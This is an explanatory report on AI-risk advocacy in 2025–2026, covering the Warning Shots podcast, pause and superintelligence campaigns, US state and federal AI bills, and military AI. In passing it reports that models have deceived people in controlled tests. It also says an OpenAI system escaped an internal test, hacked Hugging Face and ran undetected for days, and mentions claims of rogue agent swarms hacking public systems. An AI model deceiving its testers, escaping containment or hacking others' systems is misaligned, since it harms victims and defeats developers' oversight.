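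The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, hired Sherman in 2025 to build a network of podcasts. The center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* describes the aim as making AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation". The center dismissed him soon afterwards. According to *dirk's quick takes*, a forum post relaying a tweet by Shapira, it did so because Sherman had said members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. dirk pointed out that this was not a call for violence. Another forum member thought an unstable listener might still take it as encouragement. A third suggested that an advocacy group that needs allies may have to avoid language that a broadcaster can use.

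GuardRailNow, a non-profit that Sherman founded, now funds the network. Its appeal to donors, *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, lists $198,728 in gifts, including $160,000 from the Center for AI Safety. The gifts are undated, so the Center may have paid before it dismissed Sherman. The network's four shows cost about $50,000 a month at the time, so the gifts would have covered about four months. There is no public figure for *Warning Shots* alone. Sherman also asked the public for $300,000 in *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, but by June 2026 he had raised only $250, from one supporter.

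There is no public audience figure for *Warning Shots* either. GuardRailNow says the network's podcasts and videos "reach millions", and the Center for AI Safety credited *For Humanity* with more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 2025. But a visitor to the donor appeal noticed that many of the network's videos had a lot of views and very few likes, and asked whether it had bought the views. Lindsay Langenhoven, a staff member, replied that engagement varies widely and that the network had "recently prioritized reach". She did not say whether it had paid for views, though she had said elsewhere on the page that donations would partly fund advertising. Advertising is a legitimate way to find an audience, but someone who sees a video through an advertisement is probably less interested than someone who looked for it.

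Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to estimate how much AI safety channels achieve per dollar. Michael Dickens reworked their data in a comment and ranked the AI Risk Network sixth of ten, with about eight views per dollar. Shapira's *Doom Debates* came last, with one view per dollar. Shapira replied that most of his show's value came from the chance that it would keep growing and become a major influence. That may be true, but every small channel could make the same argument. The estimates date from September 2025, when *Warning Shots* was about two months old.

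### From headlines to a call to action

A typical episode takes five to eight stories that seem unrelated and presents them as a single story. On 26 April 2026, for example, the hosts discussed a leaked Anthropic model, Chinese copying of American models, a plan by the United Arab Emirates to run half its government through AI agents, a criminal investigation of OpenAI, a robot that won a half marathon, and local opposition to data centres. The published summary concludes that fewer people are in control than the public has been led to believe.

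This method suits listeners who would otherwise miss a pattern, but it leaves little time for detail, and the show's notes are sometimes wrong or misleading about military matters. On 15 March, the AI Risk Network told listeners that the Pentagon had banned Claude over concerns that it might be sentient. The official memorandum was based on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. A week earlier, the notes had described OpenAI as handing control of its models to the Pentagon. But OpenAI had kept them in its own cloud with its own safety software, though it is debatable how much control this gives the company.

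The podcast emphasizes its warnings more than its requests for action. Most episodes end by asking people to comment, subscribe or watch more. Podcast notes for 21 episodes between November 2025 and May 2026 link to the Center for AI Safety's page for contacting officials only twice.

### The episode on classified networks

On 5 May 2026 the network published episode 40, *The Pentagon just handed AI the keys. Nobody voted on that.* A few days earlier, the Pentagon had announced that it would put models from most of the leading AI companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified networks. The hosts covered this and seven other subjects in 30 minutes, an average of less than four minutes each. The others were a Senate event on extinction risk, air traffic control, medical AI, a shop selling humanoid robots, an AI football coach, Go players who had come to depend on AI, and automated data centres.

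The title is correct in the narrow sense that Congress did not vote on the agreements and the public has not seen the contracts. But voters had elected the president whose defence secretary made the agreements, and Congress had used the previous year's defence law to encourage the military to adopt AI. A fairer complaint would be that neither the election nor the law settled what the military may use the models for. The title also makes the change sound more sudden than it was, since Claude had been on classified systems since 2024.

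The hosts worried that these models make things up, behave in ways their developers don't fully understand and have deceived people in controlled tests. Shapira still argued that if the government is going to use AI eventually, starting now gives it more time to find the faults. Sherman asked who would know if a model was doing something unexpected inside a secret system. With a consumer product, users and outside researchers can notice a fault and publish it. Google's employees had made a similar point in their April letter.

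Which of them is right depends largely on whether the Pentagon looks for faults, because an army that doesn't will learn very little from early use. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the department has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk to civilians. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers to monitor systems that the suppliers own. Both points support Sherman, but he overstated his case if he meant that classified systems have no oversight. The Pentagon has its own testers, and congressional auditors examined its AI projects that autumn.

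Shapira set a stricter condition for air traffic control. He said the important question was whether anyone was building a careful, audited system in which humans check the results and correct mistakes. If he had applied the same condition to the classified networks, he and Sherman might not have disagreed much. According to the episode's summary, all its stories show institutions adopting AI faster than anyone is building the oversight, which adds up to "a transfer of control that nobody explicitly chose".

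### The strike on the girls' school

To support his case, Sherman cited a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. He said the strike killed 180 people and that he believed AI-assisted targeting was involved.

Independent reporting supports part of this. As NOTUS reported, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had apparently mislabelled. They were also using AI at the time. WBUR (2026) reported on 2 March that US forces had used AI tools, reportedly including Claude, in the opening attack on Iran.

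None of this establishes that AI helped select the school. An AI system could have put the building on a target list because of the outdated label, but an analyst using the same database could have made the same mistake. The public can't easily find out, because the military has not disclosed which decisions it automates. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) described key details of AI's role in the war as largely hidden from Americans. Sherman's belief is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the episode's summary at least presents it as a belief.

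The strike also took place about two months before the agreements that the episode criticised, so it can't have resulted from them. It better illustrates Sherman's question about oversight, because if outsiders can't learn whether a model contributed to a mistake that killed schoolchildren, they are unlikely to learn about smaller mistakes.

### What the programme asks for

The hosts of *Warning Shots* object to military AI but make no specific request about it. In late May they discussed Pope Leo's warning about AI weapons, and the episode's summary called the race to build AI into weapons "one of the most dangerous things we could be doing". But the podcast notes do not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a rule on human control, a limit on contracts or a vote for any of the Senate bills. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, has a draft treaty, and even QuitGPT asked people to cancel a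 subscription.

The hosts state their goal for advanced AI in general more clearly. They want to slow or stop its development. The AI Risk Network's *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They're Still Racing* (2026) discusses statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that they would be willing to slow down if everyone else did. The network saw this as a failure of governance and coordination, since no company will go first. In October 2025, the network devoted an episode to a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public consents and scientists can show that it is safe.

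When the show does ask listeners to contact elected officials, it sends them to the Center for AI Safety. On the August 2025 version of the Center's page, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, users entered an address, chose topics and received a draft message, which they could edit before the Center sent it. By January 2026 the page had become *Take Action on AI*, which invited people to advocate "responsible AI development and regulation". It warned that superintelligence might threaten human survival, but did not mention weapons, a pause or any particular bill.

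The AI Risk Network has nevertheless called this page an "AI Pause Petition" in notes for *For Humanity*. Someone who follows the link expecting to demand a pause may send a message that asks for something much milder. A senator's office would learn from it that a constituent is worried about AI. That has some value, but the office would not learn how the constituent wants the senator to vote.

The hosts' most concrete position is their support for slowing the construction of data centres, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run their models. By the show's count in April, at least 12 states were considering restrictions. All three hosts supported the principle, for somewhat different reasons:

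- Shapira conceded that it was inconsistent to hold back while China kept building, but thought that "imperfect friction is still friction".
- Zafiris pointed out that local people pay through electricity prices, water and land, while most of the profit goes elsewhere.
- Sherman wanted to show politicians that the public has not consented to building as fast as possible.

Restrictions on new data centres might delay future models for both soldiers and civilians. They would not affect the software already on the Pentagon's networks, and the government could still give the military priority on the available capacity.

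### Purity tests and Senator Sanders

In January 2026 the hosts debated whether "purity tests" were holding the AI safety movement back. They discussed whether campaigners should insist on the risk of extinction, or start with harms that people already see and work with anyone who cares about those. Their immediate example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced content that raised child-safety concerns just as the US military was adopting it. The hosts considered whether parents' anger about that content might lead them to worry about larger risks. In February they returned to whether campaigners should focus on extinction or on other concerns, such as job losses, water use and the concentration of power.

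A broader message brings in more allies, but they may want different things. Someone who opposes a data centre because it will raise their electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds it in the next county. However, lawmakers count votes regardless of motive, and a campaign that accepts only allies who share its reasons will have very few.

An ally's politics can also cause trouble, as happened with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. He had been calling for a moratorium on new data centres since at least December 2025, and the show had covered this sympathetically. In spring 2026, by the show's account, he held an event in Washington on extinction risk with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger and two prominent Chinese scientists, who argued for international cooperation. Some critics on the right accused Sanders of giving away state secrets, being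 soft on China and using AI to promote socialism.

Zafiris called politics "the fog machine obscuring the bigger fire". The episode's summary accepts that Sanders is polarising and that his involvement polarises the issue, so people who might have listened stop paying attention. But it still credits him with bringing up the danger in front of people who had some power to respond. The hosts face a dilemma, because almost all the sponsors of that year's bills on military AI were Democrats. A campaign that avoided partisan figures would have had hardly anyone in Congress to work with, while one that relied on them would have struggled to win the Republican votes it needed.

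### Influence on officials

No known evidence shows that *Warning Shots* changed what any official said or did. The closest contact was in December 2025, when The AI Risk Network published Sherman's interview with Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, for *For Humanity*. The episode's title called Foster the congressman who "gets" extinction risk, so he presumably took that risk seriously before the interview.

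Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. There is no sign that the podcast played any part. In his newsletter *AI #185*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the surge of public concern that month mainly to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, on top of a shift already under way. The podcast's hosts had been reporting on Sanders for months, so any influence more plausibly ran from him to the show.

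A podcast like this could still matter by helping other campaigns recruit. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that some videos introduce a subject and others persuade people to act, and that it makes little sense to judge both by the same measure. He mentions an interview that led many viewers to sign up for PauseAI. *Warning Shots* might similarly bring people to groups that lobby full time, although its regular listeners may already follow several similar channels and know the subject.

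Trazzi's best example suggests that the show could also get more of its existing audience to act. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video entirely about emailing one's representatives, which led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A larger channel's film on AI risk in general, made with the same campaign group, had 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. The first video seems to have done better because it kept returning to one easy task. *Warning Shots* usually covers several stories and puts the link at the end of the notes, if it includes it at all.

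Episode 40 would have been a good opportunity to try this approach. Senator Slotkin's bill was already before the Senate, and listeners with a senator on the Armed Services Committee had five weeks to ask for a particular clause in the committee's draft of the defence bill. The episode's published notes didn't mention Slotkin's bill, and ended with a link to the video and an invitation to subscribe.

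## Campaigns for laws on advanced AI

The hosts of *Warning Shots* direct listeners to another organisation when they want them to act. Several such groups lobby for AI laws full time. Most want rules for the few companies that build the most capable models, regardless of who uses them. Others want governments to stop the development of these models altogether. The best-known early attempt was an open letter.

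### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2015 scientists' letter on weapons, released a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories wouldn't agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

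Politicians became much more active on AI in 2023. In May, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. In July, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

Much of this would probably have happened without the letter. ChatGPT had become widely known that winter, and GPT-4 came out the same month as the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, left Google in May to speak about the dangers of AI, and soon afterwards the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The best evidence for the letter's influence is an April statement by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They agreed with the letter's core message,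 though not with its more alarmist claims, and called for a world summit on AI. The letter evidently helped them make their case, but the EU had been working on the law since 2021.

Political attention to AI faded. Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of forums on AI and published a bipartisan roadmap in May 2024, but by that December Congress had shifted from urgency to a hands-off approach, according to Axios (2024). Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. President Biden's executive order on AI ended when Trump took office. At the next big AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration.

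In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the call for a ban on superintelligence that *Warning Shots* covered. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

The 2023 letter asked for restraint for a fixed period, while the 2025 statement set no end date and instead named two conditions, scientific agreement and public support. It didn't specify who would decide when they had been met, which made it easier for people who would disagree about the next step to sign. The closest equivalent in Congress is the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until Congress sets up a system of regulation. Common Dreams called their effort "a relatively lonely fight".

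### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit founded in London, wants to prevent superintelligence and tries to persuade lawmakers individually. Its staff write to members of parliament, most of whom have never heard of the group, and ask for a meeting. At the meeting, they explain why some scientists think AI could cause human extinction and invite the member to support a short public statement. The statement, which calls for less than ControlAI wants, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and urges the British government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

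Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, according to Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers. About a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that very few were up to date on the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the campaign, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

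That is a lot of names for a small organisation, though Westminster alone has more than 1,400 members. People who agree to meet are also probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Labour made the government's promise in its 2024 manifesto, before the briefings began, so the campaign can't take credit for it. ControlAI had to get ministers to keep the promise, and they had still not published a bill when the campaign passed 100 supporters.

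The Center for AI Policy did similar work in Washington, but it brought draft legislation. Its director, Green-Lowe, counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years, though the center never had more than ten full-time employees. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, and they can't check it in this case because Green-Lowe said that naming the offices would breach Washington's norms. None of the three bills passed. In 2025 Green-Lowe told supporters that the center would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money.

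### PauseAI's protests

PauseAI relies on volunteers and public protest. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and its first demonstration took place that May outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. It campaigns for an international treaty that would halt the training of more powerful models until developers can show that these models are safe. Local groups hold meetings, hand out leaflets and help members write to their representatives. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries, though many drew only a handful of people.

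PauseAI's most productive protest made the much smaller demand that Google keep a promise from the Seoul summit to be open about how it tests its models for severe risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report at the same time. That June, about 60 protesters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two months later, PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

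PauseAI organised the letter, so it clearly helped get the 60 parliamentarians' signatures. But the letter complained about a late document, and any of them could have signed because they thought companies should keep their word, without wanting a pause.

### Petitions, phone calls and state capitols

American groups can use the telephone more effectively, because congressional offices count calls from constituents. ControlAI, which now also works in the United States, supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page with a short script for callers. Callers give their name, town and postcode and ask their representative to co-sponsor H.R. 9917. Those who reach voicemail should leave their full street address so that the office counts the call. The bill would require AI companies to keep the means to slow down or shut off their models, report serious incidents and submit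 to testing before release. The request to co-sponsor it is far more specific than the general expression of concern that *Warning Shots* listeners can send.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has focused on coalitions and on the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. ARI and its partners then collected thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's state. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* also describes a letter against the draft from over 200 state lawmakers in 42 states, led by a Democrat from Massachusetts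 and a Republican from Ohio.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* reports that critics had called the draft's override too broad, and that the new one mainly covered reporting on catastrophic risks and independent safety checks. The bill changed in the direction campaigners wanted soon after they had pressured one of its sponsors, which is stronger evidence of influence than most campaigns can offer. However, state officials had their own reasons to object, and the petitioners had opposed any override of this kind.

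ARI has since hired staff to work on bills in all 50 states. Carson argued that advocates could no longer treat the states as "a secondary front", because industry was already investing heavily in them. States have moved faster than Congress. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the "kill switch" requirement in a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

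### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

This state work depends on Congress leaving the states free to legislate. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow dozens of conflicting rules and still keep ahead of China.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led this part of the bill in the Senate, had to change it to fit the budget rules. A budget bill can pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but each provision must directly affect spending or revenue. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), Cruz therefore made some federal funding conditional on states agreeing not to regulate AI. The Markup (2025) reports that by the end, the pause had shrunk to five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband.

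Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, Inside Privacy reports. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But states would have had to show that such laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Axios (2025) reports that critics quickly objected to that wording. Blackburn dropped the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

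The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. According to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), at least four Republicans were on record against it the night before the vote. Republicans had 53 seats and could lose only three votes if every Democrat was opposed, so the provision probably already lacked the votes to survive. Nearly all the other senators, including Cruz, then voted with the winning side.

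Public pressure very probably mattered, but people who feared superintelligence were a small part of it. Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee has a large music industry, spoke of the exploitation of "kids, creators, and conservatives". Governors wanted to protect their own powers. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz blamed "outside interests". The AI safety groups benefited from a coalition that would have existed without them and that needed only a handful of Republican senators.

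Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and again gave up. ARI credited a movement of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Semafor reporters later attributed the failure to opposition within the Republican party. Both explanations can be right, since governors and parents' groups had been talking to Republicans. In December 2025, Trump then signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

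### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Senate bill

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies racing to build more capable AI "are gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views. Coxon told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and so no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

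Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this one spread so much further. One reason may be that the public had just seen AI systems escape control. In July an OpenAI system broke out of an internal test through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that millions of developers use to share AI models. According to Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the system remained active outside the test for about four days, and OpenAI didn't notice for a week.

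Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, but the order of events doesn't fit that account well.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's system hacks Hugging Face |
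| 29 July | Sam Altman meets Ted Cruz at the Capitol |
| 30 July | Senator Amy Klobuchar promises an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess |
| 31 July | Public Citizen and dozens of other groups ask Congress to investigate OpenAI |
| 4 August | The White House reviews a voluntary safety framework with AI companies |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 16 September | ARI and its allies send the Senate their minimum demands |
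| 29 September | The Senate talks are at a standstill; President Trump and AI companies sign an accord |

Klobuchar announced the bill, with the Republican majority leader John Thune as co-sponsor, almost six weeks before Coxon resigned (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Coxon therefore can't have caused the bill, but he may have made the negotiators hurry or made Republicans more willing to discuss it. By mid-September, the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters (2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent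 Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It isn't public whether the negotiators added these powers before or after 8 September.

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other lawmakers, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme because, they said, "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public systems. They too had introduced their bill well before the resignation. Solender nevertheless thinks the warnings by Coxon and other insiders revived existing proposals, which seems a reasonable description of their effect.

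In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies set three minimum conditions: binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluation of models, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups had helped to make the senators' bill urgent, but the draft would have overridden state laws, so they were partly trying to change it.

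By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the parties had not reached an agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions against models.

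As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law, and there was no sign that either chamber had voted on it. Lawmakers were already discussing plans for the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Any bill still pending when that Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

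The outcry probably explains why the accord came when it did and why Trump signed it in public. Two weeks before the signing, he had called the danger a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had no obvious reason to want an accord if the public wasn't worried. On 15 September, a week after Coxon's post, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House.

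The pressure explains less of the promise's content. The administration had been preparing a voluntary scheme since an executive order of 2 June, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that it meant to keep the details secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), over two dozen groups asked Trump to publish them, and another non-profit, Protect Democracy, sued for them. The companies also had their own reason to make voluntary commitments, which might make Congress feel less need for a law. Semafor's reporters described Trump's order of the same day as "another wrench in the works" for the Senate talks. If so, the pressure produced a promise that made the campaigners' preferred law less likely, at least that autumn.

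### Money for and against regulation

Technology companies have opposed regulation with far more money than the campaigners have. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments and supports candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up two more super PACs, one for California and one for other states. Direct access to politicians can be as effective as advertising. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped persuade Trump in May 2026 not to sign an executive order on AI.

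Companies also fund groups that favor regulation. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded two super PACs and a non-profit called Public First to support candidates who want stronger rules. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million. Urwin reports in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that Public First planned television advertisements thanking Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws.

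Carson leads ARI, which told the Senate that AI companies can't be trusted to write the rules, and co-founded a group that took $20 million from one of those companies, Anthropic. ARI still disagrees with Anthropic on some points. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would override some state laws and let the government stop a model only in extreme cases, and both provisions conflict with ARI's demands. Anthropic may have wanted to limit that power partly because the administration had put export controls on two of its models in June 2026, then lifted them within weeks.

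Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who was about to leave office, thought it hardly mattered which companies paid. He argued that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, so "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". The 2025 vote is a partial counterexample, because TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies, supported the compromise on state laws, according to IAPP, and lost. But the companies needed Congress to act in that vote, whereas they only have to cause delay when campaigners want a law passed, as in 2026.

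### China and the charge of exaggeration

Johnson's main objection to a moratorium is that "we will lose our edge to China". He also thinks the companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to. The objection about China is persuasive against an American halt that China doesn't join, particularly for anyone who expects advanced AI to determine who wins future wars. It is weaker against a law on testing, which would take a large company some time and money but still let it build advanced AI.

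People who want a halt mostly agree that it has to be international, and they think governments could verify one because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. The Center for AI Policy's model law would have made wholesalers report sales of 100 or more such chips in a quarter, partly so that the government could impose a pause if it chose to. Checking chips would be much easier for inspectors than checking the software in a drone. But China would still have to consent, and more efficient training methods could make chip counts less informative. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would accept a verifiable pause that was "truly global", but he thought it unlikely and preferred to slow China down with chip controls, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

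Johnson has also called the extinction warnings overstated. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, complained in 2023 that the pause letter distracted people from harms AI was already doing and made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

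Campaigners reply that many of the people giving the warnings built the systems and lose money by speaking out. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere person can be wrong. The Hugging Face hack is better evidence for the warnings, since it showed that a leading company could lose control of a model and not notice. It doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but most of the bills don't depend on that claim. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want an independent check on systems that break into other people's computers. As for Gebru's complaint, the later coalitions put more weight on present harms, and the letters ARI helped organise in 2026 mention children and workers as well as catastrophe.

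### Guardrails or a halt

The proposals of 2026 ranged from transparency to prohibition.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | When the government could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks | Federal authority over pauses "as needed" |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm and prove it on request | If a model was unsafe |
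| Anthropic's draft | Undergo evaluation by registered outsiders, whom they may pay | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Keep the means to shut models down; report incidents; submit to testing | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stop developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Immediately, until Congress sets up regulation |

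Moderates argue that a modest law is able to pass, unlike a halt, and would give the government the staff and information to do more later. Green-Lowe said his center was advocating only the capacity to impose a pause, not a pause itself. Representative George Whitesides, who is co-founding a House caucus on AI safety, told Newsweek that doing nothing and banning AI were not the only options.

PauseAI and its allies think a modest law might do harm by making the race to build advanced AI look supervised. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a company could pass every audit, publish every report and still build something it can't switch off. They also think that demanding a halt makes guardrails look moderate by comparison. Moderates fear that such demands will instead lead lawmakers to see every request for testing as a first step towards a ban. When asked about AI risk,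 Johnson rejected a moratorium, though most of the bills before Congress didn't include one.

Neither side has achieved much in federal law so far. The moderates have come closer, with bipartisan bills and a draft that the Senate majority leader worked on. But the demand for a halt has gained mainstream support. By December 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a former Pentagon official, was also calling for a pause. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't told his many readers what to do. People he alarmed could join either camp, which may be one reason both were pleased with him.

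### Weapons and the military exemption

Among these groups, the Future of Life Institute has also campaigned on weapons since 2015, and Public Citizen opposes autonomous weapons. ControlAI and PauseAI focus on how capable AI models become and treat the military as one of many users. The 16 September letter to the Senate mentions national security only as a reason to regulate AI companies and includes no request to limit what the armed forces may do.

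Laws on advanced AI often explicitly exempt the military. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive of them, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because EU members keep control of their own defence. The act does cover general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute lobbied for it to do. A company that sells such a model in Europe therefore has duties concerning its design and testing, but the act does not regulate an army's use of a specialised version to choose targets.

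In Congress, the two causes have more supporters in common than bills. Slotkin wrote the AI Guardrails Act on military uses. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the 2023 bill on nuclear launch, now sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Don Beyer, another sponsor of the nuclear bill, is a founder of Whitesides's caucus.

The kill switch could also bring campaigners into conflict with the Pentagon. Officials had defended the blacklisting of Anthropic partly by warning that the company might disable Claude during a war. Lieu's bill would require suppliers to build in the ability to disable their models, unless Congress exempted the copies that run on military networks.

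## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Groups that want a weapons treaty and groups that want laws on advanced AI both tell officials that the public supports them. Treaty campaigners also use public opinion as a legal argument. The Martens Clause in the Hague and Geneva conventions appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty yet covers a method of war. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). On this argument, if most people oppose killer robots, an army that uses them is already breaking the law.

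### The Ipsos surveys

The polling firm Ipsos has asked the same question in three international online surveys, the last two for Human Rights Watch and the treaty campaign. It told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

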